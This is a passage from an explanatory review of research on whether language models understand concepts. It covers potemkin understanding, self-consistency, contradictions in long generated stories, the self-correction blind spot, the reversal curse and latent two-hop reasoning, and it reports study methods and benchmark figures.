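The overall figures combine subjects with very different results. About 80% of the edits came from game theory, so the editing rate mostly reflects that subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task that required them to construct an example. These tasks could be demanding, such as filling a three-by-three grid with different payoffs so that it had exactly a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone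 might understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake with the numbers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to write or edit an example of a psychological bias, but it was wrong about 31% of the time when judging whether a Reddit poster showed one. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement over the correct answers, which were the majority opinions of three psychologists. Whether a worried boyfriend is guilty of "naive cynicism," for example, is partly a matter of opinion. DeepSeek R1 was wrong about 41% of the time on the posts but only 9% on examples from game theory, where the answers are much less open to dispute.

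### Whether people would pass

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure a human baseline, so their results don't show how much of this is peculiar to models. They published examples of mistakes that they believe people who understood the concepts would not make. Some, like the failed rhyme, are convincing, but selected examples cannot establish how often people would fail.

People also recite definitions they can't apply. A student may memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and still pick the wrong cell in a table of payoffs. This objection affects the formal argument as well as the numbers. If such students exist, F_h contains a misunderstanding that is compatible with a correct answer to the definition question, so the definition is not a keystone set. A model that fails in the same way would then be making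 a mistake that people also make.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They also tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that models that passed them were only modestly more likely to show understanding. However, to count as understanding a concept, a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The test can detect imperfect understanding, but it cannot distinguish deep confusion from an occasional slip.

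Even without a baseline, the results are good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still apply it incorrectly. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would.

### Whether a model agrees with its own examples

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or may treat it differently each time. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to tell these apart by having nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a new conversation, they gave each example back to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true example. The incoherence score is the share of cases in which the model's answer contradicted what it had set out to write, again doubled.

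Incoherence varied widely among the models. GPT-4o had the highest incoherence score, 0.64, which means its answers contradicted each other 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, or about one contradiction in 67 examples, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.04. Qwen2-VL scored only 0.13, although it had the worst results at writing examples and classifying them, so a model can be fairly consistent and often wrong.

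The score doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong. A model that writes a bad rhyme and later correctly says it doesn't rhyme gets the same score as a model that writes a good rhyme and later wrongly rejects it.

Another test covered a wider range of subjects, using questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also tried to put a subtle error into versions of the answers, and graded those too. In one case, Claude had to say how two people are related if the grandfathers of one person's father and the other person's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

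The average score on this test was 0.62, again doubled, so the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because the test misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. It is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. Some may come from arithmetic slips, or from the instruction to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct. Strict grading could help explain why o3-mini scored 0.66 here after almost never disagreeing with its own examples.

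### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin tests on the models of 2026, but related work suggests what might have changed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an item is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable items. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on one set of judgements. Their listing scores were lower, by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Opus, and both models had a large gap on tasks involving code. Turning reasoning on closed the gap where the model could carry out a rule.

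This is again the opposite of the pattern that West and colleagues found. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. To produce a complete list, a model has to include every item, but to judge, it only has to consider the item it is given. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that many methods for improving models assume that checking is easier than producing. Its experiments with invented facts found an advantage for checking, but only for some amounts of exposure to the facts in training.

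*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) is closer to the potemkin tests because it tests whether a model can use what it has understood about a situation. It covers 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life. A judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on how well they comprehended each situation and how well they reasoned about what was possible in it. Every model scored lower on reasoning, by 24% on average. The drop was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models and 5% for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.17 for reasoning.

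The size of the average drop means little by itself, since a high score may be harder to earn for the second ability. The differences between models are more informative because all of them were scored on the same two scales. These differences suggest that the gap between understanding a situation and using that understanding is much smaller in the strongest models, at least on scenarios of this kind.

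### Contradictions in long stories

Long stories test a model's use of its own text without asking it questions, because each new page has to agree with the pages the model has already written. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched the stories for contradictions, quoting both conflicting passages each time.

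In one story, a box of books has a label dated 1983, but Caroline says her grandmother donated the books when Caroline was in middle school, in the late 1970s. Each detail could be true by itself, but a writer with a clear representation of Caroline's life would have noticed that they can't both be true.

To compare stories of different lengths, Li and colleagues divided the number of contradictions e by the number of words w in units of 10,000, then averaged the result over all of a model's stories:

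Consistency error density = e / (w / 10,000)

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 |

GPT-5's figure is about one detected contradiction per 90,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Most models contradicted themselves most often on facts and details, then on the timeline. The contradictions tended to appear far from the facts they contradicted. The average distance was 31% of the story for geography, compared with 5% for confusions of narrative perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "he". This fits a failure to keep track of the story's world better than a failure to write consistent sentences.

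The number of contradictions rose roughly in line with the length of the story, so each page carried about the same risk of a contradiction, even though later pages had more earlier facts to contradict. In *ConWriter* (2026), however, the density of errors usually rose with length, though some models had a lower density in stories four times as long.

### How reliable the counts are

Li and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted ones. If it misses natural contradictions at the same rate, the true figures would be somewhat under twice those in the table.

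Two professional web novelists found only 14% to 17% of the planted errors, but they probably read very quickly, since they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days. Their results therefore don't show that o4-mini reads stories more carefully than people can.

The checker may also report contradictions that aren't there. In one published example, Sarah, a shy student, suddenly boasts to the whole class. The text mentions that her classmates were surprised, which suggests that the change was intentional. In another, John goes to the cinema "yesterday" and tells his colleagues this morning about the evening show, which is consistent.

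A stricter definition of contradiction would help. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) counts a contradiction only if the story establishes a fact, a later passage establishes something incompatible about the same thing at the same time, and nothing in that passage explains the change. By this standard, a story can put Ana's key in the box on Monday morning and in her pocket that afternoon, as long as it says or clearly implies that she moved it.

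Even real contradictions are hard to count. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) used the same kind of measure on much longer stories, with contradictions planted to test whether the checker missed errors as the text grew. The checker filed each planted contradiction under about four types of error on average, so one mistake could count several times. These measurements are more useful for comparing models than for counting the mistakes in a story.

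Li and colleagues did not run their checker on stories by people for comparison. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) make that comparison in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, using a model they had first tested on known plot holes. To create these plot holes, they picked a fact from the beginning of an old short story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original beginning to the rewritten middle and end. People then confirmed that the result contained a contradiction.

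Claude 3.5 Sonnet told flawed stories from originals 76% of the time, the same as nine English students who read a sample of the stories. Those stories averaged 731 words. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, no model scored above 61%, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's o1. People's mistakes were mostly missed details, whereas models often flagged things that made sense as errors, such as a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale.

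Ahuja and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check on its answers, look for plot holes in short texts by several models. It found them in 14% of the original fairy tales and in 27% to 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. It also found them in at least 45% of the summaries, compared with 31% of the full stories they summarized. One summary said a dragon was asleep for a year and then had it chase a prince, because the model had left out the scene in which the dragon's brothers wake it.

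The dragon is a clear mistake and supports the idea that models can drop an event without tracking what depends on it. The percentages are less certain, because the detector was wrong on about a quarter of the stories with known answers. It may also have been more likely to flag a talking horse in a modern town than in a fairy tale. Ahuja and colleagues count the horse as an inconsistency if nobody in the new setting reacts to it, but a reader might accept it as part of the story.

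### Noticing an error in its own reply

Models might contradict themselves less if they could detect a mistake as soon as they had made it. Li and colleagues found some sign that models have the information to do this. In two Qwen models, average entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities of the next token are, was 12% to 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. They conclude that these models do not make such errors unknowingly. But contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even in a correct story, so the higher entropy does not show that the models had detected a conflict.

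Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this more directly by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself must be able to recognise the error. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

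Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. Across 14 models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 62.8% on a separate set of tasks that included logic and keeping track of objects, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

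Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to the examples used for fine-tuning. In most of the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of written reasoning, the typical example contained 30 to 170 of them. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models that reason before answering should therefore have a smaller blind spot.

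However, the models had not really made these errors, and many were easy for them to recognise. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or failed to apply it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier work showing that repeated revision can also make text worse. Showing a model its own mistake often helps when the mistake is obvious, but these results give little reason to expect a model to find most of its mistakes without help.

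## Recalling a learned fact in the reverse direction

When a model checks its own reply, the reply is in context, but most of what it can tell people about the world is stored in its weights. A fact in the weights can be much easier to retrieve in one direction than in the other. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?"

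Testing whether a model can recall a fact in reverse is another way to compare the pattern hypothesis with the concept hypothesis. If a model has only learned which words tend to follow "Valentina Tereshkova was", there is no particular reason to expect it to produce her name after "The first woman to travel to space was". But a model that represents the fact as a link between a person and an achievement should be able to recall either one from the other.

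"A is B" supports "B is A" only if B describes exactly one thing. A poodle is a dog, but a dog need not be a poodle, so a model would be right not to reverse that sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) limits the problem to reverse questions whose answers follow from the original fact. The best-known experiment also meets this condition, because each of its descriptions fits only one person.

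### Invented people, described in one order

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. For example, Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne became the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". No model could have been trained on these facts before.

The experimenters divided the facts into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence gave the name before the description, and in the second, the description came first. The third group presented each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts appear in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, so the first two groups had 900 documents each. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups, then asked it about the first two in new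 wording, starting sometimes from the name and sometimes from the description.

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because an answer had to match the expected text exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. The 96.7% shows that the model had learned the facts in the second group, but it almost never succeeded when asked to describe the same people from their names.

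A model could score near zero even if training had made the right answer more likely, but not likely enough to come first. The experimenters checked this for the name-first facts by giving GPT-3 a description and comparing the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. With 30 names per run, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but the correct name had a lower average log-probability than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs.

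Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse. They tried to prevent it by changing the training settings, using a Llama model, and training on a larger set of 100 facts per group, each with 100 paraphrases, but none of these changes worked. They also trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed more than 80% of these instructions when the question came first in the training sentence, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

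### Celebrities and their parents

A second experiment used real people and no extra training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent it had named. It gave the celebrity's name at least once for only 33% of those parents. For example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

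This is weaker evidence than the invented facts, because outsiders can't check what GPT-4 trained on. Its training data may well have named Cruise before his mother far more often than the other way round. Training may also have taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children.

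The two percentages are not directly comparable either, because the 79% covers all the celebrities and the 33% covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly. Its score in the first direction on those pairs was therefore 100%, so any inconsistency in its answers could only lower its score in the reverse direction.

### The same fact in the prompt

The most important control in the original study tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt in one order and asked about it in the other. All four sizes of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The models could therefore use a statement in reverse when it was in the prompt. But the test was easy, because a model could answer by copying part of the statement.

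Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made copying much harder by putting all the training documents about the invented celebrities into Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, so that the model had to find the right person among many. They also fine-tuned the same model on the documents and asked it the same questions without the documents in the prompt. For each description, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct name and to three wrong ones.

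With the documents in context, Gemini was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred wrong names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the question. The below-chance score therefore reflects both a preference for familiar answers and a failure to reverse the facts. The contrast with the in-context score is still strong evidence that the model could do the reasoning but couldn't apply it to what it had learned by fine-tuning.

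Having the text in context gave a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. One used nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another used a large hierarchy of invented categories modelled on real animals and objects, and fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may conclude that eagles are birds partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

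### Why a fact is more flexible in context

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, compare the problem with an old finding about rats that ignored the food and water in a maze because they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the food or water, so they had learned where it was before they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. In their view, training stores information in a form that suits the prediction the model is making, and the model may not be able to use it later for a different task.

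They illustrate this with a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle":

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The table gives their predictions. Small models trained from scratch on 1,000 made-up entities behaved the same way, scoring close to zero in the last case.

A related experiment changed the task instead of the order. The models learned many codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with their codes. They could recite a codebook from memory and encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. But some pairs had appeared in training only in the codebook, never in an encoded message. When a message used those symbols and the codebook was not in the prompt, the models almost always failed to encode it. This failure resembles that of the models that defined a concept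 correctly and then misapplied it, but here the experimenters controlled everything the models had learned.

One remedy is to have a model draw these conclusions in context and then train on them. In the earlier of the two studies, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the documents and these additions together. Gemini answered the reversed celebrity questions about as well as it had with the documents in context, and it did better on several other tests. The method works by supplying the missing sentences, so it helps only with the kinds of conclusion that someone thought to generate.

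Another remedy is to put the relevant document back in the prompt when someone asks a question. The *Latent learning* experiments did this with a search that always found a relevant document, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the models reversed most of the facts. But the models had to learn to use such documents, and accuracy was only about 12% when no training document contained a fact in both orders. A real search would miss some documents, so these results show how much retrieval could help at best.

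### What next-word training rewards

The most likely cause is the way models are trained. Suppose a training sentence is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". By the time the model predicts the title, it has processed the name, so training makes the title more probable given the name. But when the model predicts "Daphne", it has not yet reached the title. Training on this sentence therefore never rewards the model for predicting the name from the title, which is what the reverse question requires.

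Training could still have this effect indirectly. Each step changes weights that the model also uses for other predictions, so learning about Daphne Barrington might change how it represents the film. Berglund and colleagues point out that nothing in the training step makes this happen. They call the update "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction, not on questions someone might ask later.

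Another possible cause is that models don't understand inverse relations, such as father and son. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this cause from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families, many of which appeared with their relationships stated both ways. For the test families, the training data contained only sentences such as "A is the father of B".

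| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation? | Reverses the order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | No | Above 95% in the best training conditions |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Yes | Far lower |

To answer the first question, the model must know that "father" and "son" are inverse relations, but the answer still comes after A, as in training. The second question uses the same word as the training sentence and reverses only the order. The gap was similar for friendship, although "friend" means the same in both directions. It almost disappeared when the training text included people's jobs in both orders. This is good evidence that word order caused the failure in these models. Zhu and colleagues did not run the comparison on a model with ordinary training, whose knowledge of such relations may be less consistent.

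### The same person as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that training in one direction has so little effect on the other because models fail to connect, or bind, two representations of the same person. The model's early layers form one by combining the tokens of a name in the question. Later layers form the other when the name is the answer, and the model predicts the name's tokens from it. Training a model to produce Daphne Barrington's film as an answer may therefore have little effect on what it retrieves when the film is in the question.

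Wang and Sun tested this by removing the names. Each person or thing had its own learned list of numbers, which the model received directly, so it never had to assemble a name from tokens. Ordinary models then learned to reverse facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first and an answer that always came second would score 0.5. When the same entities had two-token names, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of model size. Models can therefore learn reversal through next-word prediction, but having to read and write names interfered with it.

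They also describe a second difficulty, which arises when names overlap. Let *a* and *b* be the model's representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. Let *g*ₐ and *g*_b be the gradients, which give the direction in which each representation affects the error, and let η be the size of the training step. In a simplified layer, the change to the first person's representation is:

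Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α · β) g_b

The first term is the intended change from training on the first person. The second comes from training on the other person and grows with α · β, the overlap between the two patterns. This term is zero if the names have nothing in common, but if they are similar, learning about one person also changes what the model has stored about the other.

Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts the representation of the answer instead of the tokens in its name. It could reverse many facts, but did worse when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that kept the names apart improved it considerably. However, they had to tell the model where in the network each representation would be, and they used artificial names. They present the binding account as a conjecture, and it is plausible for these small models. Their experiments do not address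 whether it explains the failures of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

### Training on sentences that seem to say nothing

In February 2026, Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reported that a model could learn some reversals from next-word training alone, without any reversed sentences. They added statements that contain no new information, which they call an identity bridge. If Alice's husband is Bob, the training and test questions look like this:

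| Stage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, repeated six times | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Training | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Training | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

The first and third questions teach the model that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name. The second teaches it who the wife of "Alice's husband" is. If the model treats the two expressions alike, it will give the same answer when asked who Bob's wife is.

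Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. With the added statements, it got about half the test questions right, compared with none when it trained only on who each woman's husband was. They also proved a version of the result for a much simpler one-layer model. In that model, ordinary training gives the correct wife exactly the same score as every other woman in the set, which matches the failure to find any preference in GPT-3. Training with the added statements gives her the highest score.

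The method's success depends heavily on the wording of the questions and the length of the names. When the second question was "The name of Alice is?", the model learned no reversals and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob, because it had learned to repeat the name in the question. Accuracy was almost 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Most names and descriptions in ordinary text are longer than that, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause of the problem than as a practical fix.

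### Filling in blanks

Changing the training task is a more reliable fix. Masked training hides words anywhere in a sentence, and the model has to restore them from the text on both sides. When the hidden words are "Daphne Barrington", the model must predict her name from the film, which next-word training on the same sentence never requires.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two forms of masked training. The first used models like BERT, an older type of language model that processes the whole sentence at once. The second kept next-word prediction but put a copy of each sentence, with blanks in it, before the complete sentence, so the film's title was already in context when the model had to predict the name. In each test, the models were trained on many facts in both orders and had to reverse others they had seen in only one order.

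| Test | BERT-style masking | Next-word training with masked copies | With the source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-word training scored close to 0% on all of these. The last column shows what happened when the experimenters hid other words but never the source, which is the person or thing that comes first in the training sentence and that a reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0%. Masking therefore helps only if the model sometimes has to predict the source during training; being able to use text on both sides is not enough. On the made-up symbols, the BERT-style model succeeded reliably only if training sometimes hid each end of the fact.

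This also clarifies the result about Alice and Bob. Both versions of the added statements made Alice an answer, but only the successful version made her the answer to a question about a wife. The model seems to need to predict the source, but it also has to learn which question the source answers.

Masking still leaves something to explain. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill a blank before B, whereas the reverse question, "B is ...", has its blank after B. Jeon and colleagues explain the connection with a one-layer model of a kind called masked diffusion, which writes text by filling in blanks. The support that B gives to the answer A is a product of two numbers:

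Support for A = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of where the two words appear. The attention weight α measures how much the blank draws on B, which depends on their positions. Learning to fill a blank that comes before B increases Y(A, B), and the model can use the same number when the blank comes after B, as long as α is still large enough. Larger diffusion models showed the signs that this account predicts, but the proof covers only the simple model and makes assumptions about attention. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that such models still fail on some reversals.

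### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have a single representation of the fact, or it might have learned two separate associations, like the two halves of a bilingual dictionary. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a single representation in the models' internal activations. They recorded the activations when a model produced B after "A is" and when it produced A after "B is". For both kinds of masked training, the two recordings were far apart.

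They could still have been connected in a regular way. A model might turn any fact round by making the same change to its representation, as if by adding a fixed list of numbers. To check for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the representation of each reversed fact from that of the original:

Δ(reverse) = fact − its reverse

Δ(other) = fact − a different fact

They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the models trained with masked copies, the classifier could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style models, it mostly could not distinguish the reverse from another fact about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models stored the two directions separately.

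The classifier was linear, so it could only detect a difference that shows up as a weighted sum of the activations. A model could reverse facts by a regular but more complicated operation that this analysis would miss. The two recordings would also differ somewhat anyway, because one has to lead to the word B and the other to A. The measures also conflict on a detail. The distances suggest that the models trained with masked copies group facts by source more than the BERT-style models do, but the classifier results suggest the opposite. Separate storage is the simplest reading of the evidence, but a connection is still possible.

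The one-layer account of diffusion models fits this reading. In that model, Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers, and masked training increases both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. A model could then answer every question about a fact correctly from two one-way associations. Evidence from direct edits to a model's weights also fits this reading. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes how an edit can change the answer in one direction but not the other.

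### Questions that include the answer

Models' scores depend heavily on the format of the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on the invented celebrities, then asked them both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the results for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Scores on the open questions measure how many of the expected words the answer contained.

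| Order in training | Open: describe the person | Open: name the person | Multiple choice: pick the description | Multiple choice: pick the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 95.6% | 2.2% | 66.8% | 70.3% |
| Description first | 5.7% | 91.0% | 25.5% | 27.8% |

For the name-first facts, the model almost never produced the name from the description, but it picked the right name from a list 70.3% of the time. The second row is stranger, because the model could name the person when asked directly but did little better than guessing when the name was one of four options.

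Lin and colleagues found a likely reason by asking models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. This model began with a person's name in 89% to 100% of cases. Starting with the name works for facts it learned with the name first, but not for facts it can recall only from the description. In one case where it had learned the description first, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him.

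They take the success on name-first facts as evidence that models understand that A and B are the same. The result shows that the model could do more with a fact than finish the sentence it came from. But because the options supply the names, a model can take each name in turn, recall its description in the order it learned, and check whether it matches the question. It never has to recall a name from a description, so its success does not show that it could.

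### Recall in people

People also find some things harder to recall in reverse. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several memory experiments in which backward recall was harder. In one of them, changing how the material looked on the page affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two may partly depend on different processes.

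These experiments mostly test memory for sequences, though, and a person who needs a moment to say which letter comes before Q can usually work it out. In the invented-celebrity test, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no effect this stark in people, but they did not give the test to human readers, so there is no direct comparison. Still, someone who had read thirty sentences about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and could describe Uriah Hawthorne's work, would probably have some idea who composed it.

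The difference between recalling and recognising is a closer parallel. People often can't recall an answer but correctly expect that they would recognise it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models, using real facts and much stronger models than the earlier studies.

### The effect in newer models

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the original passage up to the missing words, to see whether the fact was stored in its weights. If it was, they asked direct questions, whose answer came later in the passage, and reverse questions, whose answer came earlier.

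GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed, if it answered without reasoning first. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. When GPT-5 could reason first, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

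Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and sometimes fail to recall it. The multiple-choice results can't establish this, because a model can start from each option and recall the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help partly in the same way, since a model can think of likely candidates and check them one by one. Calderon and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning helps models find facts they already have. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts stored in their weights that they couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had failed to reproduce from the original passage.

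The 9-point gap is much smaller than the fall from 96.7% to 0.1% in the original experiment, but the two figures measure different things. A fact on Wikipedia usually appears in many other texts, often in both orders, so a model may have learned each direction separately. The invented facts in the original experiment appeared in only one order. When experimenters control the order in this way, recent models still fail almost completely. In the 2026 experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model could recall almost no facts in reverse after ordinary next-word training.

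Current models can therefore answer most reverse questions about well-documented facts, and they do best when they reason first. They are more likely to fail on facts that few texts mention. When given the original passage, Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. When asked directly without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of those facts, compared with 84.6% for popular pages. The controlled experiments of 2026 used much smaller models, so they don't show whether the largest models would still fail to name Uriah Hawthorne after training on text that presents the facts about him in only one order.

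## Combining facts learned from separate documents

Answering a reverse question takes only one stored fact, but many ordinary questions require two. One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, finding the year and then finding the host. Researchers call 1984 the bridge entity because it links the two facts, though the question never mentions it.

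The two facts may come from documents that have nothing else in common, such as a biography and a history of the Olympics. Under the pattern hypothesis, a model could complete a sentence from either document without connecting the two facts, but under the concept hypothesis, a model that has learned both should be able to connect them through the year they share.

Written reasoning makes this much easier. Once a model has written that Johansson was born in 1984, the year is in context and only a one-step question remains. The harder test requires the model to answer immediately, without writing down the intermediate fact. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought can't see steps it doesn't write down.

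### Right answers that use only one fact

The question about Johansson is a poor test of latent reasoning. She is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and a model could learn to associate them without using the year. The United States is also a common answer to questions about countries, so a model might guess it no matter who the question was about.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test to rule out both shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text. They dropped any question whose person or place appeared in the same document as the answer. They also dropped questions that give away the bridge, such as those about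 the country of the University of Washington, and questions whose answer follows from a more direct fact. The Johansson question fails this last check because she was also born in the United States. This left 7,232 questions.

To catch guesses, they asked each model the same question with the name taken out, so that it referred only to the year "the person" was born. If a model still gave the right answer, the question did not count for that model. Nor did it count if the model wrote down the bridge before answering. The score covers only questions for which the model could recall both facts separately:

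Score = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose two facts the model can recall

Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 8.4%, followed by GPT-4o at 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning.

However, the low scores mostly reflect one kind of question. More than 96% of the test questions use a year as the bridge, because the search for shared documents removed most of the others.

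| Bridge | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

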